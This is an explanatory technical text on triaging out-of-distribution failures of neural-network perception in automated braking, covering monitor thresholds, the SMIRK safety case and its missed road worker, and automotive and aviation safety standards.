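The team can also use the discarded failures to estimate what share of errors on unfamiliar inputs the monitor catches. An estimate within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 failures that people have confirmed. Collecting that many from recordings would take far longer than using the discarded ones, since in the illustration only 900 inputs in a million are errors on thinly covered inputs. However, a generator that searches for weak spots may find errors that are easier or harder to detect than those that occur on real camera images, so the team needs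 to check the estimate against whatever real failures it has.

The same pictures can help set the monitor's threshold. In the driving experiments, the VAE warned of 111 more crashes at the 5% threshold than at the 1% threshold, but its needless alarms under changed conditions rose from 619 to 1,027. A team needs figures like these to choose between the two settings, and it could not calculate them if it had deleted every picture above the lower threshold.

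*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) compared ways of building the dataset used to set a monitor's threshold, and found that including generic examples of threats could make the monitor worse. Thresholds set with prior knowledge of the threat also gave better results than those set without it, so a test on the same kinds of threat will overstate how well the monitor handles new ones. The team should therefore choose changes that its own cameras are likely to meet, and keep some kinds for the final check. For example, it might set the threshold with rain and blur, then measure missed errors and needless rejections with fog and glare.

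A test generator can also search directly for errors that the monitor accepts. Dola and colleagues built their VAE into a version of DeepXplore that keeps only failures the VAE accepts. If the finished system uses the same VAE as its monitor, these are errors the monitor would miss. Across eight networks, the combined search found 332 such failures from 1,600 seeds, compared with 121 for ordinary DeepXplore, in about the same total running time. This makes it a strong test of a system that uses the VAE as its monitor, but if the VAE is only a test filter, the search hides the failures that the VAE rejects.

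*EvoEye* uses the monitor's mistakes to improve it. It collects the unsafe frames that the monitor missed, together with the safe frames from the same drives, into a Hard Set. It then searches for scenes that expose the monitor's blind spots and trains the monitor on them. With the same budget, this improved the monitor more than collecting scenes without guidance or searching for unsafe driving, both on the Hard Set and on the ordinary test set. Unguided collection sometimes made the monitor worse. With the threshold set so that the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of safe frames, unguided collection raised the share of unsafe frames detected at intersections from 25.2% to 42.0%, but lowered it on the highway from 25.0% to 14.9%. All the evidence comes from two kinds of scene, so it is too early to say how widely the method works.

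*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this link between testing and monitoring as a general design. A learned controller runs under a monitor, with a simpler, verified controller ready to take over. Testing supplies the monitor's list of failure modes and its threshold settings. Under the proposal, each learned component would also report "unknown" when its operating assumptions no longer hold. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the design, which depends on testers passing on the failures they find.

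For the same reason, a team should store the pictures its filter rejects, with each picture's score and any label a person has given it. Before an update changes the monitor's threshold or retrains its detector, the team can list the stored failures that the old monitor rejected and the new one would accept. In the ageing-camera example, these would be the pictures with errors between 0.065 and 0.078, which the team could test before the update reached any car.

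## Using out-of-distribution failures in a safety case

A team that stores its rejected failures still has to decide how each one affects the safety case's claim that the car is acceptably safe. If engineers delete a failing picture and record nothing, they are implicitly claiming that the failure doesn't matter, but nobody can check that claim because it has no evidence and isn't in the safety case.

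### The claims behind a discarded failure

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this brake is acceptably safe on country roads in clear daylight". Nobody can test that claim directly, so the team splits it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and splits those again until a test report or an analysis can support each one. For the brake, the first sub-claims might be that it brakes for pedestrians in its path and that it brakes for nothing else. A failure that contradicts a sub-claim weakens every claim that depends on it until the team repairs the system or shows why the failure is harmless.

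Three arguments can justify leaving the system as it is. The network may never receive the failing input while the car relies on the network. If it does, the monitor and the fallback may prevent harm. Or the wrong output may be harmless even if the car acts on it. Each argument holds only if all its sub-claims hold.

| Line of argument | Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
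| The network never receives the input | The input cannot occur inside the ODD | Written limits for each ODD attribute, sensor specifications, recordings from real use | The input may simply be rare |
| | The system does not operate outside its ODD | Tests of the check that switches it off | Drivers can take the system to places where the input occurs |
| Monitor and fallback prevent harm | The monitor rejects the input | The monitor's results on confirmed failures of this kind | The car may act on the wrong output |
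| | It does so in time | Measured delay, speed and stopping distance | The car may reach the person first |
| | The fallback is safe on this input | Tests of the whole car with the monitor's rejection in force | The rejection may itself cause a crash |
| The wrong output does no harm | The car recovers before anyone is at risk | Tests over the whole approach | A brief error and a lasting one look the same in a single picture |

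Even for coloured noise, the first line of argument depends on a working camera. Cheng and colleagues note that a camera cannot record random noise if its hardware and software have no faults, so a team can discard the noise picture on these grounds only if it also shows that the car detects a faulty camera and stops relying on it.

The team also cannot assume that the monitor will reject an input just because it looks strange. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three monitors on four image classifiers, using random noise among other inputs. They set each monitor to reject 95% of the noise images. On one network, the monitors also rejected between 0.5% and 8.5% of ordinary photographs. On another, VGG16, they rejected over 97% of the photographs, because they rated most of the noise as more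 familiar.

The second line also needs all three of its parts at once. Suppose a kind of input occurs in a share p of encounters, the monitor rejects a share r of the resulting failures in time, and the fallback handles a share f of those rejections safely. If the network always fails on such inputs, the share of encounters in which nothing protects the pedestrian is

p(1 − rf).

With r at 90% and f at 95%, 14.5% of these encounters remain unprotected. A team that tested only the monitor would estimate 10%. To be 95% confident that r is at least 95%, the team would need to test the monitor on 59 independent, confirmed failures of this kind and have it reject all of them in time, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

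### How the SMIRK case treats rejected inputs

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. In its six stages, a team decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet, turns them into measurable requirements, and then justifies the data, the training, the independent tests and the installation in the complete system. The method calls for 34 items of evidence. The safety case's top claim is that SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component meets the safety requirements allocated to it within the ODD.

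Two of the component's requirements can conflict. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away, and it must reject "false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The second requirement guards against ghost braking, but a pedestrian can also look unlike the training data.

SMIRK's monitor, an autoencoder, runs only after the detector finds a pedestrian, so it can block braking but cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds away, the detector examines the latest camera picture. If it finds a pedestrian, the autoencoder rebuilds the patch around the detection and compares the average squared error with a threshold of 0.004. If the detection passes this check and a set of simple rules that exclude absurdities such as a flying pedestrian,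 SMIRK brakes at full power. If the autoencoder rejects the patch, SMIRK does not brake and the driver stays in control, but gets no warning because SMIRK has no user interface.

The monitor can therefore cancel a braking action but cannot start one. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor does not run.

For ghost braking, the sub-claims about the monitor and fallback have reasonable support within the simulation. The autoencoder rejected all the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in the model tests. The longest processing time in the system tests was 51.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about one metre. Not braking for a cone is the right behaviour, so the fallback is safe too. This support does not cover the last 10 metres, where Borg and colleagues switched the monitor off because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

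### What the monitor did to the road worker

AMLAS requires separate data for development, the developers' internal tests and independent verification. Borg and colleagues used different human figures in each set.

| Test pictures | False detections within 80 m | Missed pedestrians within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests: woman in casual clothes, man in business casual, spheres, cones | 444 without the monitor, 13 with it | 173 without the monitor, 193 with it |
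| Verification: woman in business dress, boy, road worker, cubes, pyramids | 330 without the monitor, 23 with it | 165 without the monitor, 2,927 with it |

In the internal tests, the monitor removed 431 false detections and 20 correct ones. In verification, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. Of those correct detections, 2,546 (92%) were of the road worker, 203 of the boy and 13 of the woman. The monitor did what its requirement describes, since the worker does not resemble the training data. But he is inside the ODD, and the car should brake for him.

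Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. It does on the measure they chose, with 2,927 misses in 92,592 pictures, or 3.2%, against a limit of 7%. They give no separate rate for the road worker, but their tables allow an estimate. SMIRK missed him at least 2,591 times within 50 metres, and each figure appears in about 30,700 pictures at that range. It therefore missed him about 8.5% of the time, which is above the limit, compared with under 0.2% without the monitor.

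The published argument does not mention this. Borg and colleagues call the children the most troublesome group, although SMIRK missed the boy in only 249 pictures within 50 metres. AMLAS also requires a log of erroneous behaviour, which is the natural place to record failures on unfamiliar inputs. SMIRK's log lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's unreliability at close range, but not the road worker.

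The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem either. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the worker, and it passed again when the testers varied the numbers slightly. If the monitor had an 8.5% chance of cancelling the brake in each encounter with him, all eight runs with him would still succeed about half the time, since 0.915^8 is 0.49. The true chance per encounter may differ, because the rejections may cluster at certain angles or distances.

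Each rejection is more serious because SMIRK treats an object it has rejected once as an anomaly from then on, whatever later pictures show. This sensibly stops a cone from triggering the brake on a second look. But if SMIRK rejects the road worker in the first picture, the car won't brake for him during the whole approach, when it could otherwise have checked him again a tenth of a second later.

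The monitor may still be worth having. About 97% of the test pictures contain a pedestrian, but on a real road most objects the radar reports would be something else, so there would be many more chances for ghost braking. This supports using a monitor that rejects cones and accepts road workers, which the team cannot develop if its tests leave out people who look unfamiliar.

In the 16,838 pictures taken from more than 80 metres away, SMIRK missed the boy in 4,035 (24%) and reported 507 false detections, most likely because it placed its box badly around such a small figure. Borg and colleagues also exclude these failures from the safety case, as outside the ODD. That reason does not quite fit, because the ODD as they summarise it has no distance limit and the 80 metres comes from the performance requirements. A child that far away on a clear day is an ordinary sight on a country road.

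The failures can be set aside on other grounds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds and needs about 24 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². If the detector misses the boy at 90 metres but finds him at 75, the car still stops in time, and the detector found him in 99.4% of pictures within 80 metres. The third line of argument therefore holds, and the evidence for it is already in the paper. The choice of grounds matters if the team later raises the speed limit, because they would have to recalculate the stopping distance, while "outside the ODD" would still seem to apply.

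### Where the case leans on the simulator

Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and their case claims safety only in the simulator. Within that limit, much of the case is strong. Engineers who had no part in developing the network ran the verification tests on figures that the developers had held back. The researchers also published the counts for each group of pedestrians, so readers can find the road worker's miss rate.

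The simulator makes some of the sub-claims true by construction. Nothing appears on the simulated road unless a script puts it there, so the network never receives a snowy picture or a second pedestrian. On a real road, the same sub-claim would need a check that switches the brake off when conditions leave the ODD, and SMIRK's listed requirements don't include one. An early version of the monitor scored the whole picture. It showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out basic shapes because the background overwhelmed them. The final version uses only the patch around the detection. The published tests vary the figure, distance, angle and speed, but not the weather or the light.

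The same simplicity makes the monitor's success with basic shapes weak evidence about real objects. SMIRK's developers added pictures of cylinders to the training data and found that the detector needed them to learn to tell people from shapes, but a real roadside has bins, deer, signs and bent branches. In the simulator, the radar returns one standard signal for every pedestrian and a simple spherical one for every shape. Because the radar starts the whole sequence, a real person whose radar signal was too weak would never reach the detector.

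The fallback is the least supported part of the safety case. When the monitor rejects a detection, the case relies on the driver to brake if the object is a person. The only evidence for this is the hazard analysis, which rates the driver's control as high when the system misses a pedestrian, and no driver took part in the tests. Relying on the driver is defensible for a feature that only assists, because a rejected detection leaves the pedestrian no worse off than in a car without SMIRK, provided that drivers do not pay less attention because they have it.

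The system tests also do not measure harm. A pedestrian scenario passed if SMIRK started to brake, but in two of the 25 scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian, once at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16. Triage of generated failures would have the same problem, because a correct output that comes too late does not protect anyone.

Zheng and colleagues propose documentation that would make such assumptions easier to check. Each learned component would have a written contract stating the conditions it assumes, such as sensor quality and the ODD, and the properties its outputs should have under those conditions. A team that discarded a fog picture because the brake never operates in fog would have to add "no fog" to the contract's assumptions. Someone could then check whether any part of the car enforces that assumption.

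### What standards and regulators ask

ISO 21448 is the road vehicle standard that applies most directly to these failures, because it deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a provisional version in January 2019 and the full standard in 2022. As Borg and colleagues describe it, the developer identifies the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, judges whether the resulting risk is acceptable, and changes the system if it is not. The developer then tests the known hazardous scenarios, and does further testing to find unknown ones and estimate how likely they are.

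Henriksson and colleagues summarise the standard as dividing all scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. A test generator that finds a genuine failure moves a scenario from "unknown and unsafe" to "known and unsafe". The developer may then judge the risk small enough to accept, but must record that judgement. If a validity filter deletes the failure before anyone sees it, the scenario goes back to being "unknown".

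ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a team can't discard a failure outside the ODD if drivers will predictably use the system there, as in the Autopilot crash of 2016. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so a team that finds an adversarial pattern has to deal with it in its security work. Henriksson and colleagues argue that the process should lead to a requirement for a runtime monitor. But in their own results, monitors set to reject 95% of a collection of unfamiliar photographs also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones.

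ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related AI in series production road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals with undesired behaviour of the whole vehicle, including behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs. A wrong output on a generated picture therefore matters because of its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. The document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build what ISO calls "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". It covers machine learning in general, without the details of deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to specify a threshold for an OOD detector. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO issues to meet an urgent need. On 10 February 2026, ISO marked it as due for revision (stage 90.92).

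UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, is a standard for judging the safety case of an autonomous product, such as a self-driving car. It is meant for products that operate without human supervision, so it fits a driverless taxi better than a driver's aid like SMIRK. The safety case for a driverless car can't rely on a driver to brake.

In aviation, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published the proposal, which does not bind manufacturers, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It builds on an earlier concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 AI assists people and Level 2 AI works in a team with them,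 so neither level covers a system that lands an aircraft by itself. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, EASA defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a particular machine-learned component, rather than the whole aircraft, is designed to operate. An approach in light rain may therefore be within the aircraft's permitted conditions but outside those of its runway detector. A failure there is a problem for whoever decides when the aircraft may use the detector. The paper also lists EASA among the authorities that stress the need for OOD monitoring.

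### Triage for one failing input

The team in the opening example has a picture in which its brake's detector misses a man wearing reflective bands. If the brake has the same ODD and order of checks as SMIRK, the team can go from this picture to an entry in the safety case in six steps.

1. Recognisable? Two people who have not seen the seed picture label the altered one separately. Both see a man crossing the road, so the expected output is "pedestrian". If nobody could label it, the team would keep the picture and change the expected output to "no braking".

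2. Inside the ODD? The team compares the picture with the written limits instead of with the training data. The road is a single lane of asphalt, the day is clear, the man is upright, and the list of pedestrians includes male road workers. The answer is yes. For the same man at night the answer would be no, and the team would have to show that the brake switches itself off after dark.

3. Reachable? The team has to establish that a camera can record something like this picture, and roughly how often. Road workers wear such clothes every day, but the IIHS tests in which similar strips defeated real brakes took place at night, and by day the bands reflect much less light towards the driver. The team should film a dummy on a track by day, with the bands and without them, to rule out a flaw in the generated picture as the cause.

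4. Caught by the monitor? In this design the monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it cannot catch a missed one. The team should still run the autoencoder on the patch that shows the man. If the autoencoder rejects him, retraining the detector won't help, because the monitor will then cancel the brake, as it did for SMIRK's road worker.

5. Harmful if missed? A single missed picture does no harm. At 70 km/h the radar alerts the system 78 metres before the collision, and the car needs 24 metres to stop, so it has about 2.8 seconds, or 28 pictures, in which to find the man. But he wears the bands throughout, so the detector may miss him in all 28. The team runs the whole approach in the simulator, repeats it on the track, and records the speed at impact. If the car does not brake, only the driver can prevent the collision.

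6. What does the team record? The entry holds the picture and its seed, the labels, the ODD attributes, the evidence that it can occur, the versions of the detector and monitor with their scores, the result of the full approach, and the decision. It also names the sub-claim that the failure contradicts or the line of argument that justifies discarding it.

If the track tests confirm the failure, the team cannot use any of the three arguments for this man. He can appear inside the ODD, the monitor cannot help, and the detector misses him until the collision. The failure contradicts SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, and the team cannot use the 7% limit to excuse it by averaging him with everyone else. The team has to retrain the detector, adjust the monitor to accept him, and set a separate limit for people in work clothes. Excluding such people from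 the ODD would not work, because the car has no way to keep them off the road.

The same steps lead to different decisions for other failures.

| Failing input | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Child missed at 90 metres but found at 75 | The car still has room to stop | Discard, and recalculate if the speed limit rises |
| Coloured noise that the detector reports as a pedestrian | A faulty camera could produce it, and the monitor may reject it | Discard only after tests show that the monitor rejects it |
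| Man missed in heavy snowfall | He is outside the ODD, but a driver may still be relying on the brake | Keep until the brake switches itself off in snow |
| Man in reflective bands, missed throughout the approach | Nothing in the car prevents the collision | Repair |

The two discards are provisional. Hodge and colleagues say that a team has to maintain a safety case for as long as the system is in use, and that the system should log any evidence that would invalidate the case. The team should therefore record in each entry what would reopen it, such as a higher speed limit, a new camera or a different monitor threshold. If a report from the road describes an input that the team had recorded as impossible, the team should immediately reopen that entry and every other entry that relies on the same sub-claim.
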